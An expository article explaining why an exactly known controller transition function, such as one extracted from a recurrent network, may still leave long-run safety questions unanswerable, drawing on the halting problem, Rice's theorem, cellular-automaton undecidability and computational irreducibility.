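# Knowing a controller's transition function versus predicting its long-run behaviour

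## Controllers, transition functions and long-run properties

A controller is a rule that receives observations and chooses actions. A simple example is a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Many controllers today are recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as the network's memory, so the network can respond to earlier events as well as to the latest observation. The transition function, or update rule, takes the current hidden state and observation and gives the action and the next hidden state. The controller's environment, which control engineers call the plant, is everything the controller acts on and observes.

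Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, sometimes recover a transition function in a form that people can read. This function describes a single step, but most safety questions concern thousands of steps or all future time. Even an exact description of one step does not always answer them.

### The closed loop

A controller produces behaviour only when something connects it to an environment. Its action changes the environment, the changed environment produces a new observation, and that observation goes back into the controller. Controller and environment running together in this way form a closed loop. Write hₜ for the hidden state at step t, oₜ for the observation, aₜ for the action and xₜ for the state of the environment. Two equations then describe the loop:

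Controller: (aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = f(hₜ, oₜ)

Environment: (xₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = g(xₜ, aₜ)

The transition function is f. Knowing f alone gives only the first line, but predicting the long-run behaviour requires both lines and the starting values.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes neural agents with almost the same equations. The main difference is that its environment rule returns a set of possible next states, whereas g returns one. The set expresses uncertainty without assigning probabilities, and a system has a property only if it holds on every run that the sets allow.

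For the simplest recurrent network, f fits on one line. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula which, in the letters used above, is

hₜ₊₁ = σ(U oₜ + V hₜ + b)

Here U and V are grids of trained weights, b is a list of trained constants, and σ is typically a fixed nonlinear function. A second, linear formula turns the new hidden state into an output, which determines the action. Anyone who has the weights therefore has f exactly. Interpretability researchers instead want a description of f that a person can follow or a checking program can handle.

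### A robot with one bit of memory

Some controllers are small enough to write out in full. Consider a robot in a corridor. It has one bit of memory, which holds a direction, and one sensor, which points in that direction and registers whether a wall is directly ahead. While the way is clear the robot keeps moving. At a wall it flips the bit and moves the other way. Its transition function has four entries:

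| Memory | Observation | Action | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | clear | move right | right |
| right | wall | move left | left |
| left | clear | move left | left |
| left | wall | move right | right |

The table describes the controller completely because it has a row for each of the four combinations of memory value and sensor reading. A controller with finitely many memory states is called a finite-state controller. In *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning*, Patsantzis (2025) writes such controllers as sets of entries (q, o, a, q′), each meaning that in controller state q, on observation o, the controller takes action a and moves to controller state q′. Patsantzis distinguishes controller states from environment states. The entries don't model how actions change the world, and a separate program has to run them in a loop, passing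 observations in and actions out.

The robot is now in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall beyond each end. It starts in cell 2 with its memory set to right.

The way is clear, so the first row of the table applies. The robot moves right and its memory stays the same. The table fully determines this step from the memory and the sensor reading.

Finding where the robot will be after 1,003 steps takes more work. One method is to run the loop 1,003 times, looking up a row and updating the position each time. A shortcut also works here because the robot's behaviour repeats. Starting from cell 2, it moves through cells 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and back to 2, and after these eight steps both its position and its memory have returned to their starting values. Dividing 1,003 by 8 leaves a remainder of 3, so the robot will be where it was after three steps, in cell 5. The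 length of the cycle depends on the corridor as well as the table, so it can't be read from the table alone. In a corridor of n cells (n being at least 2), the cycle lasts 2(n − 1) steps.

A third sort of question covers every starting state and all time, such as whether the robot ever tries to drive into a wall. The five-cell corridor allows ten combinations of cell and memory, and checking one step from each shows that it never does. The same is true in any corridor of two or more cells, because the robot moves either into a cell that its sensor has found clear or, at a wall, back the other way, where the cell behind it is free. In a one-cell corridor, though, the same four rows make the robot try to drive into a wall on every step, so the table alone doesn't settle the question.

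Bonet, Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Automatic Derivation of Memoryless Policies and Finite-State Controllers Using Classical Planners*, consider a similar robot in a corridor of five cells, with a mark A at the left end and a mark B at the right. The robot starts in one of the two leftmost cells and must visit B and then return to A. A controller with two states can do this. It goes right until it observes B, switches state, and goes left while it observes no mark. The controller has no entry for two of the six combinations of state and observation, and the run ends if the robot meets one of them, as it does on arriving back at A. Bonet and colleagues add that the same controller works in a corridor of any length and from any starting cell except B. Their method guarantees correctness only for the problem from which it derives a controller, so a claim about other corridors needs its own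 argument, which is easy to give for a corridor this simple.

They also note that, when actions have fixed effects, a controller and an initial state determine a unique trajectory. Even so, finding that trajectory may require working through it step by step, and someone who has done this may still know nothing about the trajectories from other initial states.

### Properties of runs

A run, or path, is the sequence of joint states the loop passes through. A joint state is the hidden state together with the environment state. The horizon is the number of steps over which someone predicts or checks behaviour. A bounded property concerns a fixed number of steps ("the robot reaches cell 5 within ten steps"), and an unbounded property concerns all future time ("the robot never leaves the corridor"). Hosseini and colleagues make this distinction in temporal logic, a formal language for statements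 about time. Four of its operators, including "always" and "eventually", make a formula unbounded. Adding a limit of k steps makes the formula bounded, because it then reduces to a finite combination of statements about particular steps.

Reachability is the question of whether some run ever enters a given set of states. If those states are collisions, engineers want the answer to be no. They also use the word for a more demanding question, whether every run enters a set of goal states. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) formulates this second question as whether, given the system's dynamics, the controller brings the system from every allowed starting state to the goal within T steps. This version covers all starting states but only a finite time, and a guarantee can also do the reverse.

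The distinction between safety and liveness goes back to Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something eventually will. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized both ideas by treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch with no continuation in P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P.

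"The robot never drives into a wall" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at an identifiable step and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The robot eventually reaches the right-hand end" is a liveness property. No finite record of the robot's movements can refute it, since the robot might still get there later. Adding a step limit turns it into a safety property under the same definition, because "the robot reaches the right-hand end within ten steps" can be seen to fail at step ten.

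Alpern and Schneider separated the two classes because they call for different proofs. To prove safety, one usually finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of clear cells between a right-moving robot and the wall ahead. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot reaches the right-hand end and does not turn back before then" combines the safety property of not turning back early with the liveness property of arriving.

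Knowing the rule supports a prediction here that a record of behaviour does not. Suppose an observer has watched the robot for eight steps in the five-cell corridor and wonders whether it will ever stand still. The record alone cannot rule this out. An observer who also knows the table and the corridor can see that the joint state has returned to an earlier value and conclude that the robot will repeat these eight moves for ever. This inference works only if the loop is deterministic and a joint state repeats exactly. A loop with infinitely many joint states may never repeat one.

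A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Individual questions in an undecidable class may still be easy, as the questions about the robot were. For the neural systems that Hosseini and colleagues study, checking bounded properties is decidable, but checking unbounded properties is undecidable in general.

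### Cellular automata and partly observed decisions

Research on long-run prediction also often uses cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once by one fixed local rule. In the simplest versions, each cell is either on or off, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries contains the whole rule. Because there is no separate environment, this rule is the complete law of the system, which makes cellular automata a clean test of what follows from knowing such a law.

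In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), each action moves the system to a new state with certain probabilities and may earn a reward, but the agent receives only an observation, which many states may share. Memory helps because earlier observations carry information about the state that the current one lacks. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) explains that a finite-state controller and the POMDP it runs in together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The chain's states are all the combinations of an environment state with a memory state. One of the paper's test problems, involving drones, has about 520,000 environment states, so a controller with only three memory states produces a chain with up to 1.56 million states. Long-run questions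 in this setting are usually about a probability, such as the chance of ever reaching a target.

### Why extraction raises the question

Extraction means producing a manageable description of a network's transition function, such as a table or a decision tree. People usually do it to learn how the network behaves over many steps. Because formal guarantees are difficult to give for recurrent networks, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a finite-state controller, combine it with a finite model of the environment and pass the result to existing verification tools. Hudák and colleagues have the same motive. The expected reward of a recurrent network is in general intractable to compute exactly, so engineers estimate it from simulations, whereas a verification program can calculate the value of a finite-state controller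 from the model. Someone who edits a learned rule has a similar need, because they can usually see the edit's immediate effect but not its long-run effect.

A complete extraction agrees with the network's transition function for every hidden state and observation. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* gives equivalent trees for controllers without memory. A partial extraction covers only some components or is supported only by sampled inputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) build tables from the hidden states that a network visits on random inputs and leave unobserved transitions undefined.

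Complete extraction goes further than prediction requires in one respect. As Marzari and Marchesini point out, some combinations of hidden values cannot arise from any history of interaction, and an error confined to those combinations would never affect a run. But finding out which combinations can arise means reasoning about many steps, so a researcher cannot safely ignore such errors without first answering part of the long-run question.

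Fidelity measures how often an extracted rule makes the same choice as the network. A rule can have high fidelity and still produce entirely different long-run behaviour. Suppose an extracted table gets the last row wrong and has the robot stay put at the left-hand wall. In a corridor of 501 cells, the original robot completes its cycle in 1,000 steps, and the two tables disagree on one of them, so the fidelity is 99.9 per cent. But a robot using the extracted table stops permanently when it first reaches the left-hand wall, while the original travels back and forth for ever.

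Even a controller that matches the correct one on every input up to some length can fail on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller for binary addition that reproduces every correct sequence of actions on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It has only three more states than the correct controller (14 versus 11).

How much such errors matter depends on what happens to the network afterwards. Carr and colleagues, like Hudák and colleagues, extract a controller to use in place of the network. If it matches the network poorly, performance may suffer, but the guarantee still covers the controller that runs, to the extent that the model of the environment is right. An interpretability researcher usually leaves the network running and offers the extracted rule as an account of it. A proof about the rule then applies to the network only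 if the two agree in every situation the loop can reach. Papazov and colleagues prove their extracted controllers correct for inputs of any length. For this method of extraction, they extend the result to the neural controllers on the explicit assumption that no further run would change the extracted table. Their evidence for that assumption comes from a finite number of runs; in the example they plot, the table stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.

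## Undecidability theorems for programs and cellular automata

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is undecidable, even though the program's full text is provided and anyone can use it to work out each step of the run.

To prove this, suppose that some algorithm H correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program stops on that input. Given H, we can write a program D that takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

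Half of the problem remains solvable, because if a program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. A class of questions is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Likewise, if a deterministic closed loop ever reaches a collision from a given start, a long enough simulation will show it. A simulation that has found no collision so far does not rule out a later one, unless a joint state has repeated, as it did for the robot in the corridor.

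### Rice's theorem

A program computes a function that maps each input to the program's output, or to no output if the program runs forever. A property of this function depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs, not on the program's code or speed. The property is non-trivial if some programs' functions have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and correctly decide whether its function has any given non-trivial property. Two such properties are "outputs 0 on at least one input" and "produces an output on every input".

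Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated his theorem for the set of all outputs that a program produces. Textbooks now usually state it for the function that a program computes or for the set of inputs that a machine accepts. *Rice's Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2024) proves the version for accepted inputs by a reduction, which means showing that an algorithm for one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. The reduction for functions assumes that an algorithm R decides whether a program outputs 0 on at least one input, and that someone wants to know whether a program P stops on an input x.

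1. Choose a program G that has the property, such as one that outputs 0 on every input.
2. Write a new program Q. On any input y, Q sets y aside and runs P on x. If that run ends, Q discards the result, runs G on y and outputs whatever G outputs.
3. If P stops on x, Q produces the same outputs as G, so it has the property.
4. If P does not stop on x, Q never gets past its opening stage. It produces no output on any input, so it lacks the property.
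5. Apply R to the text of Q. The answer is yes if P stops on x and no if it doesn't.

R would therefore solve the halting problem, so R cannot exist. The proof does not require running Q, and Q is easy to write down even if P never halts.

The empty function has no output for any input. The argument works for any non-trivial property that this function lacks. If the function has the property, as it does with "never outputs 0", the same argument applies to the opposite property. This is sufficient because an algorithm that decides a property also decides its opposite.

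These proofs rely on programs that may run forever without an output, whereas a controller always produces its next action. But Rice showed that his theorem about sets of outputs still holds if every program produces an output for every input. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions it sets in advance.

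For example, a program can take a number n, simulate P on x for n steps, and output 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Computing each output takes a limited and predictable amount of work, but deciding whether any output is 1 is equivalent to deciding whether P stops on x. Similarly, someone who has a controller's exact update rule may be able to calculate any given step but unable to answer a question about all of them.

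Hadzilacos points out that the theorem does not cover every property of a machine. His examples concern Turing machines, which have a finite table of states and a head that reads, writes and moves along an unlimited tape. Whether a machine has exactly 15 states is decidable, and so is whether it ever moves left when it starts on an empty tape. A machine that moves at every step reads only blank cells until its first left move, so its state alone determines what it does next. If a state repeats before then, the machine will move right forever. Whether a machine halts on an empty tape is undecidable.

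Questions about how a machine behaves during a run therefore need their own analysis, and most questions about controllers are of this kind. Cellular automata are a closer comparison than programs that return a result because, like controllers, they keep updating indefinitely.

### Limit sets and nilpotency

The theorems in this part concern cellular automata on a row of cells that extends without end in both directions. A configuration gives the state of every cell at one moment. Applying the local rule to all cells at once turns a configuration c into the next one, G(c), and t steps turn it into Gᵗ(c). If C is the set of all configurations, then Gᵗ(C) contains those that can appear at step t. The limit set contains the configurations that can still appear after arbitrarily many steps:

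Ω = G(C) ∩ G²(C) ∩ G³(C) ∩ …

A simple example is the rule under which each cell, holding 0 or 1, takes the smallest value among itself and its two neighbours. Each 0 spreads by one cell in both directions at every step, so after t steps every unbroken run of zeros is at least 2t + 1 cells long. A gap of five zeros between two ones can therefore occur at step 2 but not later. The limit set consists of the configurations with no finite gap of zeros between ones, so any ones form a single unbroken block.

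A cellular automaton is nilpotent if every starting configuration eventually turns into the same uniform configuration, which then never changes. Boyer, Poupet and Theyssier (2006) describe this as having a limit set that contains only one configuration. The smallest-value rule is not nilpotent because a row of all ones never changes, even though zeros take over from almost every start.

Jarkko Kari proved in 1992 that nilpotency is undecidable for one-dimensional cellular automata. His proof uses square tiles with a colour on each edge. Neighbouring tiles must match in colour along their shared edge, and tiles cannot be rotated. No algorithm can determine, for every finite set of tile designs, whether copies of them can cover the infinite plane. The problem remains undecidable for sets in which the tiles above and to the left of a position together allow at most one design there. *Undecidable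 problems concerning CA* (2026), a set of lecture slides, shows how to turn such a set into a cellular automaton.

The cells hold the tiles along one diagonal of the plane. Each cell reads its own tile and the next one along the diagonal, then changes to the tile that fits the corner between them, so each step produces the next diagonal. If no tile fits, the cell enters an extra error state, which spreads to any cell that reads it.

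If the tiles can cover the plane, a diagonal of that covering is a starting configuration that never produces an error, so the automaton is not nilpotent. If they cannot, then for some n they cannot cover an n-by-n square. A cell still free of error after 2n steps would be the lower right corner of a correctly covered square of that size, which is impossible. Every cell is therefore in the error state by step 2n, whatever the starting configuration, and the automaton is nilpotent. An algorithm that decides nilpotency would thus solve the tiling problem.

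For any computable formula that sets a test length from the number of states, some nilpotent rule takes longer than that to clear every starting pattern. Otherwise, one could decide nilpotency by checking whether a rule has cleared every starting pattern after that many steps. This check would be finite because, under the rules just described, a cell's state after t steps depends on only t + 1 starting cells.

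### Rice theorems for cellular automata

Hurd, in *Formal Language Characterization of Cellular Automaton Limit Sets*, proved that, like nilpotency, whether a given string of cell states can occur in a rule's limit set is undecidable. Kari (1994), in *Rice's theorem for the limit sets of cellular automata*, then proved that any property held by some limit sets but not others is undecidable, a result as general as Rice's.

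Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, extended this to automata with a fixed number of states, and they derived the general result from the one about nilpotency. Suppose that an algorithm decides some property of limit sets, and let N be an automaton to be tested for nilpotency. Guillon and Richard take two automata, G₀ with the property and G₁ without it, and use them to build automata F₀ and F₁. F₀ behaves like G₀ on ordinary stretches of cells and F₁ like G₁, but both can also carry coded stretches, each containing a simulation of N and a stored configuration.

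If N is nilpotent, the coded stretches cannot last, so F₀ has the same limit set as G₀, and F₁ has the same limit set as G₁. If N is not nilpotent, a simulation of it can run for any number of steps before all the cells simultaneously release their stored configuration. Those configurations can then appear arbitrarily late whatever G₀ and G₁ do, so F₀ and F₁ have the same limit set. The supposed algorithm therefore returns "yes" for F₀ and "no" for F₁ exactly when N is nilpotent. This would make nilpotency decidable, contradicting Kari's 1992 result.

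Kari's construction used additional states to hold the coded information. Guillon and Richard had only two states, so they built their codes from patterns that the original automata can never produce. Such patterns exist only if the automaton is not surjective. An automaton is surjective if every configuration has a predecessor, that is, a configuration that turns into it in one step. The limit set of a surjective automaton contains every configuration.

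For one-dimensional automata with a fixed number of states, surjectivity and its negation are the only non-trivial decidable properties of the limit set. This is consistent with Kari's theorem, because surjectivity is not a property of the limit set when the number of states can vary. For example, an automaton with states 0 and 1 in which no cell ever changes is surjective, and its limit set contains all rows of zeros and ones. Adding a state 2 that turns into 0 at the first step leaves the limit set unchanged, but the new automaton is not surjective, because a row containing a 2 has no predecessor.

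Surjectivity is decidable in one dimension because it concerns a single step and a row can be read from left to right. Suppose each cell has two states and depends on itself and its two neighbours. To test whether a pattern has a predecessor, an algorithm can work along it, keeping a list of the possible last two cells of a partial predecessor. If some pattern leads to an empty list, that pattern has no predecessor and the automaton is not surjective. The search for such a pattern soon ends, because there are four possible pairs of cells and so only 16 possible lists.

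This method fails in two dimensions, because the edge of a partial predecessor grows with the pattern and no fixed number of lists is enough. Kari proved that surjectivity is undecidable there, again by reduction from a tiling problem. Guillon and Richard expect their construction to extend to higher dimensions, in which case no non-trivial property would be decidable there.

A limit set may include configurations that arise only from very unusual starts. The generic limit set is a topological definition intended to leave these out. Under the smallest-value rule, for example, any start containing at least one 0 approaches the row of zeros, and only the row of ones behaves differently, so the generic limit set contains just the row of zeros. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved that every non-trivial property of generic limit sets is undecidable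 too. Delacourt's earlier paper, *Rice's Theorem for µ-Limit Sets of Cellular Automata*, proves a similar theorem for the configurations that automata often reach arbitrarily late.

These results are broad, but they concern which configurations can appear late, not the order in which they appear. Guillon and Richard acknowledge that the theorem has few concrete examples beyond nilpotency and whether a particular state or pattern appears. For controllers, though, whether a particular state appears is often what matters. Guillon and Richard also cite a related theorem about the sequence of states that one fixed cell goes through, which resembles a record of one variable over time.

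### One fixed rule and many starting configurations

In each theorem so far, the algorithm receives an arbitrary program or rule, but a researcher who has extracted one controller needs an answer only about that controller. Rice added after his theorem, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." A question can remain undecidable even when the rule is fixed, however, because the starting configuration can still vary.

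A Turing machine is a finite-state controller with the tape as its environment. The observation is the symbol under the head, the action is to write a symbol and move, and the entries of its table have the same form (q, o, a, q′) that Patsantzis uses. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that one fixed table can carry out any program if the tape begins with a suitable description of that program. Publishing the whole table of a universal machine makes the extraction complete, and the environment is extremely simple. Yet no algorithm can determine for every starting tape whether the machine will stop, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

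A cellular automaton can simulate a universal Turing machine. Each cell stores one tape symbol, and the cell under the head also stores the machine's current state. At each step, the local rule writes the new symbol in that cell and the new state in the neighbour to which the head moves, leaving all other cells unchanged. No algorithm can decide, for every starting configuration, whether some cell will ever enter a halting state, even though the rule never changes. Rule 110, whose table has only eight entries, is also universal.

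The best-known example with a fixed rule is the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell on its infinite grid is either living or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Kari (2026), in *Cellular Automata*, credits Conway with showing that no computer program can always determine whether a finite pattern of living cells eventually dies out. The argument published in 1982 was only a sketch, and filling in its details is not straightforward. A detailed construction exists for the closely related question of whether a finite pattern ever leads to one that contains a particular smaller pattern.

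All these examples need unlimited storage, either an endless tape or an endless grid. The robot's corridor doesn't provide it, so questions about the robot are decidable. Whether a known controller leads to undecidable questions therefore depends on both the controller's transition table and its environment.

### What undecidability leaves open

Once the rule, the environment and the start are fixed, whether the run ever reaches a collision is a single yes-or-no question. Undecidability applies to infinite classes of questions, so it does not rule out a proof for any particular one, but it does limit every individual proof system. Suppose a computer can check every proof in a system, and only true statements have proofs. If the system contained a proof that the universal machine runs forever for each start from which it does, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the machine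 and searching through all proofs in parallel. Some true statements that the machine runs forever from a particular start therefore have no proof in the system. This argument does not show that any statements about a controller trained for an ordinary task are also unprovable.

Questions about a fixed number of steps from one given start are always decidable, because the steps can simply be run. For questions that cover infinitely many starts, Wolfram observes in *Undecidability in cellular automata* that those about finitely many steps tend to be decidable in one dimension, but that in two dimensions even questions about a single step are often undecidable. One of his examples is the surjectivity problem. Decidable questions may still require a lot of computation. For an eight-entry rule, a cell's state after 10 steps depends on 21 starting cells, which have about 2.1 million possible combinations.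 After 100 steps it depends on 201 cells, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

The theorems also don't apply to deterministic systems with finitely many joint states. Such a system eventually repeats a joint state and then cycles, so a computer can in principle answer any question about its future. The computation required again depends on the number of states. A ring of 100 on-off cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ configurations, far too many to list. A network running on a computer has finitely many states because the hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

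Even when a problem is undecidable, a search can often confirm one of the two answers. *Undecidable problems concerning CA* identifies which answer a search can confirm for several problems about cellular automata, including reversibility (whether every configuration has exactly one predecessor).

| Question | Answer a search can always confirm | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program stop on this input? | Yes | The step at which it stops |
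| Is this one-dimensional automaton nilpotent? | Yes | A step by which every start has died out |
| Is this two-dimensional automaton reversible? | Yes | A rule that undoes each step |
| Is this two-dimensional automaton surjective? | No | A finite pattern without a predecessor |

The theorems rule out only algorithms that always finish, are always right and always answer yes or no, so a procedure that may also answer "unknown" is still possible. To test a rule for nilpotency, for instance, a program could divide a limited amount of computing time between two searches. One checks whether every start has died out after 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. The other looks for a start that never dies out, trying only those that repeat one block of cells along the whole row. Each of these stays repetitive and can reach only finitely many configurations, so the program can determine whether it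 dies out. If time runs out before either search succeeds, the program answers "unknown".

A cellular automaton rule is nilpotent if every starting configuration dies out within some fixed number of steps. One search can confirm this by finding such a number, and another can refute it by finding a start that consists of a repeating block and never dies out. If one of the two searches always succeeded, together they would decide nilpotency, which is undecidable. So for some rules neither search succeeds, however long it runs. These rules have starts that never die out, but none that consists of a repeating block.

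A checking program for controllers can work in the same way. It answers "safe" if it finds a condition that holds at the start, rules out collisions and is preserved by every step. It answers "unsafe" if a simulation reaches a collision, and "unknown" otherwise. The theorems imply that every such program must answer "unknown" in some cases, but they don't establish how often this happens for the controllers engineers build.

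## Computational irreducibility and small machines whose rules are fully known

Simulating a deterministic system step by step always gives its state at step 1,000,000, but this may take a long time, and a formula might give the answer sooner. A system is computationally irreducible if finding its state at step n takes about as much work as running all n steps.

Stephen Wolfram proposed computational irreducibility in *Undecidability and intractability in theoretical physics* (1985) and developed it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He conjectured that most systems with non-trivial behaviour have no shortcut for predicting them. Many of his examples are elementary cellular automata, the 256 rules that update a row of on-off cells using an eight-entry table. Wolfram sorted these rules by the patterns they produce. Some settle into a uniform row, some repeat, some look random, and some mix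 order with apparent randomness. As Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) explains in *Setting the Demons Loose*, Wolfram held that the last two kinds have no shortcut. He also conjectured that every process that doesn't settle down or oscillate is universal.

According to Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither defines "as many steps" precisely nor gives a formal proof.

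### Making the claim precise

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) show in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the informal statement is too strict if it means that every method of prediction must pass through exactly the same states as the system. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. Because it would not produce the system's own earlier states, it would count as a shortcut, even though it would do all the work of a simulation.

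If the statement instead means only that no method is faster than simulation, its truth can depend on the computer. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. A larger machine can also speed up most long computations by any constant factor. This reading also omits Wolfram's idea that a prediction must go through the system's own steps, since a prediction might take as long as simulation but use unrelated steps.

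Zwirn and Delahaye's three-part definition concerns a function f, where f(n) can be the state of a system at step n from a fixed starting state.

1. An enumerating machine is a Turing machine that, given n, writes f(1), f(2), …, f(n) in order. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest such machine takes.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes other data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order. One fixed helper program turns each rᵢ into f(i), in a time that becomes negligible beside T(i)/i, the average cost of a step.
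3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation of this kind.

Any method of computing f(n) for an irreducible f has to come close to computing f(1), …, f(n − 1) along the way. Any machine that computes f becomes an enumerating machine if it also runs the helper program each time it writes an rᵢ. This adds negligible time, so the original machine cannot be faster than the fastest enumerating machine by more than a constant factor.

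The definition of computational irreducibility requires a single method that works for every n, because for any one n, a program that prints a stored answer is faster than any simulation. For this reason, Zwirn and Delahaye rejected definitions based on how complex each individual state is. In a sequence of yes-or-no answers, every entry is trivial to write down, but finding the right entry for each n may still take a lot of computation.

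In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) refined the definition to cover functions that are only sometimes hard to compute. If a sequence alternates between the values of an irreducible function and the number 1, half of its entries require no computation. Zwirn therefore calls a function irreducible if the condition holds for infinitely many n, and strongly irreducible if it holds for every n.

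Nobody has proved that any particular function meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list the nth prime number and two elementary automata, Rule 30 and Rule 110, as candidates. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still describes the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem, so calling a controller irreducible is a conjecture.

Irreducibility and undecidability also limit prediction in different ways. Every value of an irreducible function can be computed, given enough time. A formula that quickly gives the state at step n would not by itself be enough to determine whether a bad state ever occurs, because there are infinitely many values of n to check.

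### Rule 90 and Rule 110

The number of an elementary rule encodes its eight outputs in binary. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. This operation is called XOR. Write c(i) for the present state of cell i. After one step, cell i holds c(i − 1) XOR c(i + 1). After two steps it holds

[c(i − 2) XOR c(i)] XOR [c(i) XOR c(i + 2)] = c(i − 2) XOR c(i + 2)

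The two copies of c(i) cancel. Applying the same argument to double steps shows that cell i after four steps is c(i − 4) XOR c(i + 4). In general, after 2ᵏ steps, each cell is the XOR of the initial values of the two cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right.

Any number of steps is a sum of powers of two, so a later state can be computed with one jump for each power in the sum. Suppose that only cells 3, 4 and 5 are on at the start. Five is 4 + 1, so the state of cell 0 after five steps depends on the starting cells at distances ±4 ± 1, which are cells −5, −3, 3 and 5. Two of these are on, an even number, so cell 0 will be off. For 1,000 steps, which is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps replace a thousand updates. The cell will be on if an odd number of 64 particular starting cells are on, and off otherwise.

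Zwirn and Delahaye compare two ways of computing the nth row of Rule 90 from a start with one cell on. Simulating n steps takes about n² cell updates, whereas a direct method can write the row in time proportional to n. Yet Tabatabaei Ghomi gives Rule 90 as an example of the random-looking class for which Wolfram claimed that no shortcut exists, so a random appearance is poor evidence of irreducibility.

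Rule 110 has a table of the same size. A cell is off at the next step if it and its right-hand neighbour are both off, or if it and both its neighbours are on. Otherwise it is on. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. Universality limits shortcuts for predicting behaviour. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that no machine can reproduce the results of an efficient universal Turing machine much faster on every program, because it would then speed up every computation, including some that provably cannot be done much faster. Simulating a Turing machine in Rule 110 takes extra steps, so only a weaker version of this limit applies there.

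Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting one cell of Rule 110 after t steps is P-complete when the input's size is at least t. A problem is in the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The prediction problem is in P because a simulation needs only about t² updates. It is also P-complete because every other problem in P can be translated into this one with little computation. Cook's simulation of Turing machines took exponentially many extra steps, so their proof needed a more efficient one.

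P-completeness is evidence that Rule 110 has no fast parallel shortcut. Many processors working together can predict a cell of Rule 90 in about log t rounds, by combining the relevant starting cells in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. If a comparably fast parallel method existed for Rule 110, every problem in P would have one. The evidence therefore depends on the assumption that P contains problems outside NC, the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve this quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, so particular starts may be easy. It does not prove Rule 110 irreducible, because it does not rule out a smaller saving, such as a method that needs t^1.5 operations where simulation needs t².

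### Coarse-grained and approximate prediction

Many questions don't require the state of every cell in a row. Coarse-graining uses a fixed table to replace each block of cells with a single larger cell. The aim is to find a rule that updates the larger cells without reference to the original ones.

Rule 146 gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A cell is on at the next step if all three cells are on, or if the cell itself is off and exactly one of its neighbours is on. From most starts the pattern looks random. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block full if all its cells are on. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be on after a step only if those three and the cell on either side were all on before it. After three steps, a block is therefore full only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. This is an exact rule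 for blocks, and its long-run behaviour is simple, because new full blocks never form and existing ones eventually disappear unless the whole row is on.

In papers from 2004 and 2006, Nir Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found coarse rules of this kind for some automata previously thought irreducible, including Rule 110. Some of these rules are more informative than others. In an example from Tabatabaei Ghomi, the coarse version of Rule 110 follows Rule 0, which switches every cell off at the first step, so the coarse description is perfectly predictable but contains almost no information. In the 2013 paper, Zwirn adds that Rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain.

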